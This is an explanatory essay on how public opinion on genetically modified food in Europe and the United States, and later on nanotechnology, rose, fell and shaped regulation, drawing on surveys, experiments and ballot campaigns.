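The polls of September 2026 came too soon after the warnings to show whether fear of AI will last. Public opinion on genetically modified (GM) food has a much longer record. GM food comes from organisms whose genes scientists have altered directly, usually crops that can survive a weedkiller or kill the insects that eat them. Europeans turned against it in the late 1990s, and their governments passed strict laws that they began to loosen only in 2026. Americans ate food from the same crops for years, mostly without knowing it, and then nearly voted for compulsory labels in several states.

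### Seven surveys in Europe

The best evidence comes from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's official opinion survey. Seven times between 1991 and 2010, it asked people whether biotechnology would improve our way of life over the next 20 years, make things worse or have no effect. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) reports that the share of optimists fell from 50% in 1991 to 41% in 1999, while the share of pessimists rose from 11% to 23%. By 2005 both were close to their 1991 levels, with 52% optimists and 13% pessimists. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (European Commission), the last survey in the series, found about as many optimists (53%), but pessimists were back up to 20%.

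From 1996 the interviewers also asked whether GM food should be encouraged. The table shows the results of both questions for three countries, counting only people with an opinion on each question. The optimism score is the percentage of optimists minus the percentage of pessimists. The GM food column gives the percentage who wanted to encourage it.

| Year | Britain: optimism | Britain: GM food | France: optimism | France: GM food | Spain: optimism | Spain: GM food |
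|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 53 | not asked | 56 | not asked | 82 | not asked |
| 1993 | 47 | not asked | 45 | not asked | 78 | not asked |
| 1996 | 26 | 52% | 46 | 43% | 67 | 66% |
| 1999 | 5 | 37% | 25 | 28% | 61 | 58% |
| 2002 | 17 | 46% | 39 | 28% | 71 | 61% |
| 2005 | 50 | 35% | 49 | 23% | 75 | 53% |
| 2010 | 50 | 44% | 46 | 16% | 74 | 35% |

Attitudes to biotechnology as a whole recovered after 1999, but support for GM food rose in many countries only until 2002 and then fell again. Across the EU, 27% of people wanted to encourage GM food in 2005 and 57% did not, compared with 23% and 61% in 2010. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that people mostly associated biotechnology with crops and food in the 1990s and with medical research in the 2000s. If so, many people became more optimistic about biotechnology without changing their minds about GM food.

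The best-known measure of the backlash against GM food overstates it. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, reports that opponents rose from 39% to 53% between 1996 and 1999. Those are percentages of what he calls the "decided public", people whose answers to four questions about GM food fit one of three common patterns. About half of respondents fit none of these patterns, often because they had no answer to at least one question. Among everyone interviewed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24% while supporters fell from 32% to 21%, so the change was mostly a loss of support.

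### What set opinion off

The first GM food on British shelves caused no trouble. In February 1996 two supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was labelled as GM and was cheaper by weight than ordinary purée, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans in three years.

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. That autumn the first American soya harvest containing GM beans reached Europe. Shoppers had been able to choose whether to buy the GM purée, but they could not recognise or avoid the GM soya, because exporters had mixed it with ordinary beans and soya goes into many processed foods.

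Bonny (2003), in *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?*, traces how opposition to GM crops grew in France. Only a fairly small circle discussed the crops until late 1996. When the subject reached the wider public, people had recently learned that the authorities had let HIV-contaminated blood reach patients and that asbestos had killed workers. Many had concluded that companies and officials would hide a health risk to protect their interests. Environmental groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned first, and a farmers' union and opponents of globalisation joined them. Bonny notes that the campaigners also gained from the issue, since the campaign helped rescue Greenpeace's French branch from serious financial trouble.

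In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said on British television that eating GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and harmed their immune systems. The institute suspended him, and in 1999 a review by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, found his experiments too flawed to support the claim. By then other scientists had publicly defended him, and newspapers were attacking "Frankenstein food" almost daily.

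*GMO lobbyists think EU concerns about GMOs have gone away*, an article by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, credits Pusztai's findings with driving GM ingredients out of the supermarkets. The dates only partly support this. The frozen-food chain Iceland announced its ban in March 1998, five months before the broadcast. Gaskell attributes the ban to the Greenpeace membership of Iceland's chief executive, and says the other chains followed to avoid losing customers. The big chains did act in the spring of 1999, when newspaper coverage was at its height, so the Pusztai affair may have hurried them. People in Gaskell's British focus groups took the withdrawal as confirmation of what they had suspected, and one said, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

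This is a good example of the social amplification of risk, because a reaction to public worry gave people more reason to worry. But these events cannot account for the whole fall in optimism. In Germany the score dropped from 42 to 17 between 1991 and 1993, before any of them. In Britain it fell from 47 to 26 between 1993 and the survey of autumn 1996, when the soya was only just arriving. BSE may explain some of that fall, but the soya, Pusztai and the supermarkets can explain only the further drop to 5 by 1999. Another possible explanation for that later drop is Dolly the cloned sheep, whose birth Scottish scientists announced in February 1997. According to Gaskell, press coverage moved within days from the sheep to eugenics and designer babies.

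National campaigns also seem to have mattered. Greece had a particularly intense one, with supermarket boycotts, and its optimism score fell from 22 in 1996 to −33 in 1999, the lowest in the series.

### Why medicine kept its support

Europeans went on supporting genetic engineering in medicine while they were turning against GM food. In the 1999 survey, 16,082 people said whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged. The table shows the three common patterns of answers for four of these uses, as percentages of the decided public.

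| Use of biotechnology | Support it and see no risk | See a risk but support it | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests for inherited diseases | 51% | 41% | 8% |
| Medicines made with modified bacteria | 40% | 47% | 13% |
| GM crops that resist insects | 34% | 33% | 34% |
| GM food | 22% | 25% | 53% |

Nearly half of the decided public thought GM medicines risky and wanted them anyway. Gaskell concludes that usefulness is a precondition for support. People will accept a risk if they see a benefit and find the technology morally acceptable, but if they see no benefit, even a modest risk is enough to lose their support. The GM foods of the 1990s offered shoppers very little, because the gains from hardier crops went mainly to farmers and seed companies. In the 2005 survey, people on average considered gene therapy risky but still wanted to encourage it. GM food lost support between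 2002 and 2005 mainly among people who saw a risk but had been willing to accept it.

The European Commission's 2010 survey complicates this. In a statistical model of who supported GM food, beliefs about safety were by far the strongest predictor, ahead of beliefs about benefits, fairness and naturalness. But the model compared individuals, whereas Gaskell compared technologies. Usefulness could explain why Europeans on average accept one technology and reject another, while safety explains why one person supports GM food and another does not. The 2010 questions also left out moral acceptability, so the model could not test all of Gaskell's account.

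If the affect heuristic holds, both analyses may measure little more than a general dislike of GM food. In 1999, half of those who supported GM food and saw no risk still agreed that it threatened the natural order, and 31% of them said they dreaded the idea.

In a 2010 survey, support for genetically modifying apple trees depended on where the added gene came from. Interviewers described two ways of making the trees resist disease so that growers could spray less pesticide. Of the people asked, 33% wanted to encourage adding a gene from another species, such as a bacterium or animal, while 55% wanted to encourage adding one from wild crab apples. The second figure was about double the support for GM food in general. The wording of the two questions differed a little, but that alone can't explain a 22-point gap. Most people seem to object less to altering genes than to mixing species.

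### The moratorium and the laws

The EU approved its last GM crop of the decade in October 1998. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until there were rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. People call this halt the *de facto* moratorium because governments stopped approving crops without a law requiring them to. Bonny records that by 2003 the only GM crop growing in the EU was some insect-resistant maize in Spain.

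She also reports a Eurobarometer survey from spring 2001 in which about 71% of Europeans said they did not want GM food and 95% wanted the right to choose. A smaller majority, 56%, thought it was dangerous, and more than a quarter did not know. Many people evidently rejected GM food without being sure it would harm them.

The laws that ended the moratorium gave these people most of what they wanted. A 2001 directive tightened the safety assessment of GM crops, and two 2003 regulations required companies to trace GM ingredients and label any food in which GM material made up more than 0.9% of an ingredient. Approvals resumed in May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules.

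In practice little changed in the shops, because few wanted to sell food labelled as GM. Most farmers did not take up GM crops either, and one type of maize, grown mostly in Spain, is still the only GM crop farmed commercially in Europe. In 2015 the EU let national governments ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half did. In 2018 its highest court ruled that GM laws also covered plants made by gene editing, a newer method that can make small changes to a plant's own genes without adding any from another species.

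The European Commission's 2010 report found that support for GM food tended to be highest in countries that grew GM crops and lowest in those that banned them. Governments may have been following their voters, but it is just as possible that the bans led people to think there was something to fear.

Europe imports a great deal of GM soya and maize. Almost all of it goes to farm animals, according to GMWatch, and people who buy the meat, milk or eggs never see the label on the feed. So for more than 20 years, most Europeans have eaten food that depended on GM crops.

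### Whether Europeans stopped worrying

A 2019 survey for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses food risks, seemed to show a sharp fall in concern about GM organisms. *2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs* (2019), from ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes crop biotechnology, reported that concern had fallen from 66% in 2010 to 27%. EFSA's *Europeans on today's food issues* (2019) was more cautious, reporting that Europeans "seem less concerned" about GM organisms than before.

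The two figures come from different questions. For Eurobarometer's *Food-related risks* (2010), interviewers asked people how worried they were about each of 17 risks. The 66% reported in Faunalytics' *Special Eurobarometer* combines the "very" and "fairly" worried. In 2019, interviewers gave people a list of the topics they had heard of and asked which concerned them most. Someone fairly worried about GM food but more worried about pesticides might count in the first figure but not the second.

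| Year | What interviewers asked | Concerned about GM ingredients | Had heard of GM ingredients in food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | How worried are you about each risk? | 66% | not comparable |
| 2019 | Which of the topics you have heard of concern you most? | 27% | 60% |
| 2022 | The same | 26% | 56% |
| 2025 | The same | 25% | 59% |

The last three surveys are comparable and show almost no change. In Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2022), the overall figure understates concern among people who had heard of GM ingredients, because people could choose only topics they had heard of. Just 56% had heard of GM ingredients, and a little under half of those people put them among their main concerns. National figures ranged from 8% of those asked in Sweden to 47% in Greece.

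Far fewer people mention GM food as a concern without being prompted. When interviewers for Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2025) asked people to say in their own words what worried them about food, 6% mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology, and 28% mentioned pesticides, poisons and other chemicals.

GMWatch agrees that concern has fallen but denies that people have come to accept GM food. It argues that they worry less because they rightly assume manufacturers have removed it from their food, just as people worry less about lead in paint now that paint has none. The group has an interest in this explanation, but the surveys can't rule it out. If GMWatch is right, concern could return quickly when unlabelled products appear.

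The evidence also doesn't show that a more relaxed generation has replaced a worried one. In 2001, 64% of people aged 15 to 24 rejected GM food, compared with 75% of those over 65. Bonny reports two explanations. Either the young had grown up with the technology and would stay relaxed, or they were relaxed because they were young and would grow out of it. That younger group was aged 39 to 48 in 2025, when people aged 40 to 54 were slightly more likely than any other age group to name GM ingredients as a main concern (27%, against 24% or 25%). The questions are different and the 2025 gaps are tiny, but the second explanation looks more likely.

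The law finally began to change in 2026. The European Parliament voted on 17 June for new rules on what the EU calls new genomic techniques, chiefly gene editing, as European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) records. Brunton (2026), in *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*, writes that the regulation came into force on 16 July and has a two-year implementation period, so most of it will not apply until mid-2028. It divides the plants into two categories:

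- Category 1 covers plants whose genetic changes could also have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding. According to Lithuania's Ministry of Environment's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026), the rules will treat them much like conventional crops.
- Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes. ERA Portal Austria (2026) notes that these stay under the existing GM laws, including authorisation, tracing and compulsory labels.

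ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* adds that national governments may still ban farmers from growing category 2 plants, and that organic farmers may use neither category. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the principle behind the change as regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of the method that produced them. Older GM crops, which carry a gene from another species, do not benefit from the change.

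Europeans' general optimism about biotechnology returned to its 1991 level within six years of its lowest point. The laws written during the backlash have lasted more than 20 years and still apply to the crops that caused it. It is less clear whether they have outlasted disapproval of GM food itself. The survey series last included a question about encouraging GM food in 2010, when opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one. The laws have clearly outlasted the alarm, since few Europeans now think about the subject unprompted. That may have helped the laws survive, because a politician who proposed repealing them would gain few votes and might revive the issue.

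Gene editing may have gone ahead because few people were paying attention to it. In 2025 only 37% of Europeans had heard of new biotechnology in food production, such as genome editing, and 9% named it as a main concern. Both figures have risen since 2019, when about a fifth had heard of genome editing and 4% were concerned.

### The United States

American farmers adopted GM crops faster than almost any earlier farming technology. More than half of the country's soya was GM by 2000, and by 2012 so were 93% of its soya and 88% of its maize. The Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 that GM foods needed no special label if they were otherwise like ordinary ones. Gaskell points out that in America the regulations were in place and the public was apparently untroubled before the crops became widespread, while in Europe the imports arrived when the rules were still being debated.

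Polls of the time found more support for GM food in the United States than in Europe, though some of that support came from how the American questions were chosen. Bonny notes that a poll series backed by the food industry asked mainly about the advantages of GM food, and that even in those polls willingness to buy it fell slightly between 1997 and 2002. In 2005 Gaskell and colleagues still found that Americans thought GM food much more beneficial and less risky than Europeans did. Canadians also grew and ate GM food, but their views were closer to Europeans', so experience with GM crops does not by itself explain why Americans were less worried.

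Many Americans did not know they were eating GM food. In a 2006 poll by the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, only 26% of Americans thought they had ever eaten it, though nearly all of them must have. In 2013 William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University asked Americans what information they wanted added to food labels, and only 7% mentioned GM ingredients. When the researchers asked directly whether GM food should carry a label, 73% said yes.

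In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on most GM food sold in shops. A September poll by the University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times* found 61% of voters in favour and 25% against. Opponents then spent about $46 million, most of it from Monsanto, other seed companies and food manufacturers, while supporters spent about $9 million. The opponents' advertisements included little about whether GM food was safe. They focused on claims that the measure was badly written, full of odd exemptions, and would raise grocery bills. By late October the same poll found 44% in favour and 42% against, and the measure lost by 51.4% to 48.6%.

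Washington State followed the same course in 2013, when a measure that had led by 45 points in a September poll narrowly lost. In 2014 Oregon's measure failed by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million, and Colorado's lost by almost two to one. In each state the opponents spent far more than the supporters, which probably helped defeat the measures. It is unclear whether the spending decided the results, because support for ballot measures often falls as voting day approaches and people hear about drawbacks, and no state had a campaign without that spending for comparison. Voters who turned against Proposition 37 because of its exemptions may still have wanted labels.

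Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law without a referendum, and it took effect on 1 July 2016. Later that month Congress passed a national law that overrode it. The national law, compulsory since 2022, requires manufacturers to disclose GM ingredients, which it calls "bioengineered", but lets them choose between words, a symbol and a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Food companies had fought labels for years, but accepted a weak national rule when the alternative was different rules from state to state.

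*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018), by Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk, compared surveys in Vermont and the rest of the country before and after Vermont's labels appeared. Opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to elsewhere. The labels were in place for only a few weeks in one small state, and the result differs from the experience in Europe, where supermarkets treated a label as a warning that would drive customers away. By 2016, though, American shoppers had been eating GM food for two decades, and a label may have reassured them that nobody was hiding anything.

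### Whether the opponents were ignorant

Scientists who work on GM crops have often blamed opposition on ignorance, and the gap between experts and the public is large. A Pew Research Center survey published in 2015 found that 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults.

The strongest support for the charge comes from Philip Fernbach and colleagues, in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019). They asked Americans how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it, then gave them a true-or-false quiz on science and genetics. The more extreme people's opposition, the lower they scored and the better they thought they understood GM food. The researchers found the same pattern in samples from France and Germany, but not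 for climate change, where opinion follows politics much more closely.

The finding is about extreme opponents, and most opponents are not extreme. More than nine in ten Americans in the main sample opposed GM food to some degree, so ignorance of genetics cannot be what separates opponents from everyone else. The study measured everything at one moment, so it cannot show that low knowledge leads people to extreme views. A genetics quiz also cannot test whether people understand objections unrelated to genetics, such as the power that patents give seed companies.

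In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (2019), Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues taught students the science behind GM food over five weeks. The students became more favourable to GM food and thought it less risky. Learning the science can therefore change attitudes, at least among students who take the lessons.

However, the European Commission's 2010 survey found that most people with a science degree were unwilling to support GM food, although they were more willing than others. People who had talked about GM food or looked for information on it saw it in much the same way as people who had not. GMWatch goes further, claiming that education increases concern. In 2019, 30% of those who had studied to the age of 20 or beyond were concerned about GM ingredients, compared with 19% of those who had left school by 15. But people could choose only topics they had heard of, and educated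 people have heard of more. In 2025, 67% of the more educated group had heard of GM ingredients and 26% were concerned, compared with 47% and 22% of those who left school early. Among people who had heard of GM ingredients, the less educated were therefore, if anything, more concerned.

For *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001), Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran 55 focus groups in five countries. Participants knew little genetics, but they asked why anyone needed GM food, who would gain from it, who had decided, and what would happen if the experts turned out to be wrong, as they had been about BSE. These are reasonable questions, and knowing that ordinary tomatoes contain genes would not answer them. Gaskell heard similar doubts, especially about governments that promoted biotechnology as an industry while also regulating it.

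Some opponents don't seem to be weighing risks at all. In an American survey by Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016), 64% opposed GM food, and about seven in ten of those said it should be prohibited however large the benefits and however small the risks. Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2020 that such answers exaggerate how absolute the opposition is, and that much of it still rests on the harm people expect. People who doubt that GM food can be risk-free may find it hard to answer a question that assumes it is.

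The evidence fits a mixed public better than either caricature. The strongest opponents tend to know less than they think, and teaching can soften attitudes. But the much larger group who would rather not eat GM food saw no benefit in it, had recent reasons to distrust the companies and officials offering it, and gave up almost nothing by refusing it.

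## The historical record on nanotechnology

While European governments were blocking new GM crops, many scientists and officials expected the public to turn against nanotechnology next. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices smaller than about 100 nanometres, or a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Ordinary substances can behave differently at that size, which makes them useful in sunscreens and computer chips but might also make them harmful to breathe in. The expected backlash never came, even though nanotechnology had a famous doomsday story, committed opponents and a royal critic.

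### Why people expected a backlash

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that if such machines escaped and kept copying themselves, they might consume every living thing on Earth, which became known as the "grey goo" scenario. Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought it to a much larger audience in April 2000 with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than earlier weapons because their products could multiply and small groups could make them without rare materials or large factories. He wanted humanity to give up some kinds of research.

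In Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, swarms of microscopic robots escape from a factory in the Nevada desert, reproduce and hunt people. The same year, the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against GM seeds, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It argued mainly that nobody had properly tested whether the particles were safe.

In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles, a well-known opponent of GM food, was worried about grey goo. He wrote the next year that he had never used the phrase and did not believe in the scenario. He was concerned that nanoparticles might harm people's health, as the drug thalidomide had.

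In March 2006, about 100 Germans reported coughing or trouble breathing after using Magic Nano, a spray for sealing glass and ceramic surfaces. Six went to hospital with fluid in their lungs, and the ETC Group repeated its call for a moratorium. Within weeks, German officials found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. The name referred to the thin film it left behind.

That December, Berkeley, California, became the first American city to regulate nanotechnology, by requiring companies to report how they handled nanoparticles. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues report in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that the city's hazardous waste manager had never heard of nanotechnology until the University of California proposed a laboratory there. His questions to the university began with "What the heck is a nanoparticle?" Officials learned that scientists knew little about the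 health effects and decided this was reason enough for a rule.

### What people knew and thought

Most people had barely heard of nanotechnology. In an August 2006 poll of Americans by Hart Research, 42% had heard nothing about it and 10% had heard a lot, according to the Wilson Center's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows*. A year later, the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Awareness of and Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology and Federal Regulatory Agencies* (2007) put the share who had heard a lot at 6%. People who knew more science were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology. The National Science Board (2008) reported that 83% of Americans in the lowest-scoring quarter on a science quiz had heard nothing about it, compared with 18% in the top quarter.

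Terre Satterfield and colleagues (2009) combined 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan (*Santa Barbara Independent*). People who expected more benefits than risks from nanotechnology outnumbered those who expected the reverse by three to one. But 44% had no opinion either way, and Satterfield's team thought that views were malleable, according to Pacific Standard's *The Public Will Walk With Nanotech*.

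Few people feared grey goo, the danger that had made nanotechnology notorious. In 2004, two years after *Prey* and four after Joy's essay, Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie surveyed 1,536 Americans by telephone and found that the risk people most wanted to avoid was losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices. A later survey, reported by the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American government's research programme, asked about a list of possible dangers. "Nanobots" came last, with about one in ten members of the public concerned. Scientists had helped to discredit the idea of grey goo. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued publicly that self-copying machines of this kind were impossible, and Drexler himself said in 2004 that nanotechnology did not need them.

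The same survey, which Dietram Scheufele and colleagues published in 2007, also covered nanotechnology scientists. The scientists expected greater benefits than the public did, but worried more about pollution and long-term health effects. With nuclear power and GM food, experts had usually been less worried than the public.

The familiarity hypothesis grew out of polls like these, in which people who had heard more about nanotechnology liked it better. Hart Research's 2007 poll already provided some evidence against it. The pollsters read people a short description of possible benefits and risks, and among those who had previously heard nothing about nanotechnology, the share who thought the risks would outweigh the benefits rose from 4% to 31%.

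### Kahan's experiment

Dan Kahan's team tested the hypothesis in December 2006 with 1,862 Americans from a nationally recruited online panel. About 1,500 of them, chosen at random, read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs in random order, one on its benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and better treatments for disease, and one on its risks, such as harm from breathing in particles.

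Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, and whether by a little or a lot. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks), so 2.5 is the midpoint. They also measured people's values with 30 questions and split people at the median into individualists and communitarians, and into hierarchs and egalitarians. The table gives average scores.

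| Group | Definition only | Definition, benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Both hierarchical and individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Both egalitarian and communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Had heard some or a lot before | 3.23 | 3.11 |
| Had heard little or nothing before | 2.51 | 2.51 |

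The overall average hardly moved because people with different values moved in opposite directions. The groups held similar views without the extra paragraphs, but with them individualists and hierarchs became more favourable while communitarians and egalitarians became less so, as cultural cognition theory predicts. Liberals and conservatives also diverged, though the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not widen by a statistically significant amount.

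These changes were small. A change of 0.16 is equivalent to one person in six moving one step along the scale. Even after reading about the risks, people who were both egalitarian and communitarian still leaned slightly towards the benefits. Both groups were mildly favourable, though to different degrees, so their disagreement was weaker than the conflict over nuclear power.

Kahan and colleagues also found evidence that people who learn about a new technology early differ from the rest of the public, which would make the link between familiarity and approval spurious. Of those who had heard some or a lot about nanotechnology, 81% expected mainly benefits, compared with 47% of the rest. But the better-informed group was also less worried about private gun ownership, mad cow disease, nuclear power, pornography and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology can't explain those differences,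 so some third factor probably made these people both less worried about these issues and more likely to have heard of nanotechnology.

Individualism was one possible explanation, since it predicted who had heard of nanotechnology, as did being male, white and well educated. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* estimated that a strongly individualist white man with a doctorate had a 63% chance of having heard some or a lot about it, compared with 10% for an African American who was average in other respects. The experiment supported this explanation, because people who had known little about nanotechnology did not view it more favorably when told more. The paper therefore argues that commentators on the polls confused cause and effect.

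That criticism is mostly fair, but the evidence does not rule out that learning has some effect. Temperament may explain part of the link and knowledge another part. Reading two paragraphs also doesn't give people the familiarity that comes from years of reading about a technology or using it.

These opinions may also have been less settled than they appeared. Because nine in ten respondents gave a view, Kahan's team concluded that people react to a new technology instantly and emotionally. But 44% of respondents in Satterfield's surveys had no view. Kahan's questionnaire offered four answers, with an instruction to skip the question if unsure. Many people who would have said "don't know" to an interviewer may have picked one of the four answers instead.

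### How easily opinion moved

Kahan and Rejeski summarise two more experiments by Kahan's team. In one, people read arguments attributed to invented policy experts with recognisable values. They tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their own values, even when that expert took a position their group would normally reject. When there were experts with different values on both sides, people with different values disagreed less.

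The other experiment changed which use of nanotechnology people had in mind. Emphasizing consumer goods made individualists see more benefits and egalitarians see more risks, while emphasizing pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. Describing how nanotechnology could remove arsenic from water or protect against biological weapons made people think nanotechnology itself was more dangerous, apparently because their fear of arsenic or weapons carried over to it.

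James Druckman and Toby Bolsen (2011), in *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies*, studied opinions about carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon. They questioned voters leaving polling stations in Illinois on election day in 2008. Some voters read that nanotubes could make solar energy cheaper, and others that they might damage health. Some versions of these arguments cited a scientific study, such as one in which nanotubes had affected mice in the way asbestos does. The arguments changed opinions, but citing a study made them little more persuasive. When Druckman and Bolsen contacted people again some days later and gave them more information, people tended to interpret it in line with the view, favourable or unfavourable, that they had formed the first time.

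If first impressions harden like this, the first widely heard story about nanotechnology could have fixed opinion for years, which helps explain the urgency of the forecasts. In March 2007 the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology* quoted Kahan's warning that American opinion could divide as it had over nuclear power and global warming. The project's director, David Rejeski, said the chance to reach the public before that happened was "closing fast". The researchers said a split was not inevitable, but Donald Braman, one of the team, thought it was likely unless government, business and educators did much more to engage the public.

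### What happened to opinion

The best later evidence comes from the European Commission's 2010 survey, in which 55% of people had never heard of nanotechnology. When asked about its effect on life over the next 20 years, 41% expected an improvement, 10% expected things to get worse and 40% did not know. The share expecting things to get worse had doubled from 5% in 2005, but it was half the share who expected the same of biotechnology.

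Interviewers then described nanoparticles in cosmetics, sun creams and cleaning fluids, and mentioned that some scientists were concerned about their effects on the body. Six in ten of those with an opinion thought such uses should be encouraged. Support ranged from 83% in Iceland to less than half in Austria, Greece and Turkey. More than a third of people had no opinion, so only about 38% of everyone interviewed supported these uses, still well above the 23% who wanted to encourage GM food. On average, Europeans leaned slightly towards thinking the products unsafe, but also slightly towards thinking them beneficial. They had similarly accepted genetically engineered medicines despite the risks.

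A decade later, Tengler, Hamanová and colleagues reported a study for the European Chemicals Agency in *Understanding public perception of nanomaterials and their safety in the EU* (2020). People had become more aware of nanomaterials and thought them less risky than other modern technologies, according to ICIS's *Nanomaterials labelling has to improve to gain public's trust* (2020). Those who knew more again worried less, a correlation open to the same objection as before. Sumrein's presentation for the agency, *Public perception of nanomaterials* (2021), describes consumers as cautious but not overly concerned. Even so, 87% wanted to know whether products such as food, cosmetics and medicines contained nanomaterials. Large shares of people say yes to such questions about almost anything, as Americans did about labels on GM food.

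The most recent large survey took place in the autumn of 2024. In the European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), 76% of people in the EU expected nanotechnology to have a positive effect on life over the next 20 years, compared with 67% for biotechnology and 55% for AI. The 76% is not directly comparable with the 41% of 2010, because the answer options had changed and many of the 40% who said "don't know" in 2010 may have chosen a positive answer in 2024.

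The comparison with 2021, when the figure was 73%, is also shaky. The figure fell by 15 to 17 points in Lithuania, Portugal, Estonia and Latvia, but in all four the pollsters had changed how they conducted the interviews. In Poland, where the method was the same, it rose by 13 points.

Comparing countries within the 2024 survey avoids these problems. A majority in every EU country expected good effects from nanotechnology, from 54% in Romania to 90% in Sweden. The same respondents were divided by country on nuclear energy, with 77% positive in Czechia and 67% negative in Austria. If nanotechnology had become as divisive as nuclear power in Europe, a similar split should be visible by now. National averages could still hide a milder disagreement between people with different values, like the one in Kahan's experiment.

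American opinion is harder to follow because pollsters lost interest. The General Social Survey, a long-running national study, asked how much people had heard about nanotechnology in 2006, 2008 and 2010, and then stopped. In the early 2010s IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that a Harris Interactive poll showed awareness falling. A large public dispute was therefore unlikely at the time, but the poll doesn't show what Americans think today.

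### Why the backlash did not come

*The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology* (Simons, Zimmer and colleagues, 2009) concluded that people's favourable views rested on hope and fascination, and that they saw little risk because they had no vivid, frightening image of a hazard. It warned that news of actual harm could change this. That year, Chinese doctors reported that seven women had fallen seriously ill, and two had died, after working with a spray containing nanoparticles in a badly ventilated factory. Other scientists questioned whether the particles were to blame, and the story soon faded from the news. The lack of an accident therefore only partly explains the favourable views. Nobody campaigned on the case either, which is consistent with the social amplification theory.

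Nanotechnology did not face a large campaign. The ETC Group was small, and the organisations that had led the fight against GM food did not make nanotechnology a priority. Greenpeace UK even helped to sponsor a citizens' jury on it in 2005, together with a university research centre.

In the United States, both parties supported nanotechnology, so voters had no party cue to divide them. Bill Clinton launched the national research programme, and George W. Bush signed the law that expanded it. Republicans and Democrats in Kahan's experiment began with identical average scores of 2.66.

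Nanomaterials went into sunscreens, golf clubs, cosmetics and clothing. Unlike the first GM foods, these products benefited the shopper, and manufacturers sometimes advertised the benefit, but people barely noticed the technology. Hart Research found that older people and women, the most likely users of skin creams made with nanomaterials, knew the least about it. Hidden use can delay a public argument without preventing it, however. American shoppers also ate GM food for years without knowing it, then came close to voting for labels once campaigners raised the subject.

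The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology in 2003, when few products were on sale. Their 2004 report dismissed grey goo as a near-term worry, but recommended keeping manufactured nanoparticles out of the environment as far as possible until scientists knew more. The European Parliament later called for a ban on nanoparticles in food. EU law has required labels to identify them as "nano" in cosmetics since 2013 and in food since 2014. These steps may have left campaigners unable to complain that nobody was in charge. Or they may have made little difference, since most people had never heard of the products or the rules.

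All of these conditions held at once in a single case, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the calm. The absence of a campaign and of a party dispute seems to have mattered most. A reported accident caused no alarm, so the lack of a disaster is not enough to explain the calm. Neither is low visibility, since GM ingredients were also hidden and eventually caused alarm. It is unclear whether early government attention mattered.

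### Judging the forecasts

The familiarity hypothesis was never properly tested, because the public never became familiar with nanotechnology. As far as anyone measured, Americans remained favorable toward it while their awareness stagnated. Europeans became both more aware and more positive, but the surveys cannot show that one led to the other.

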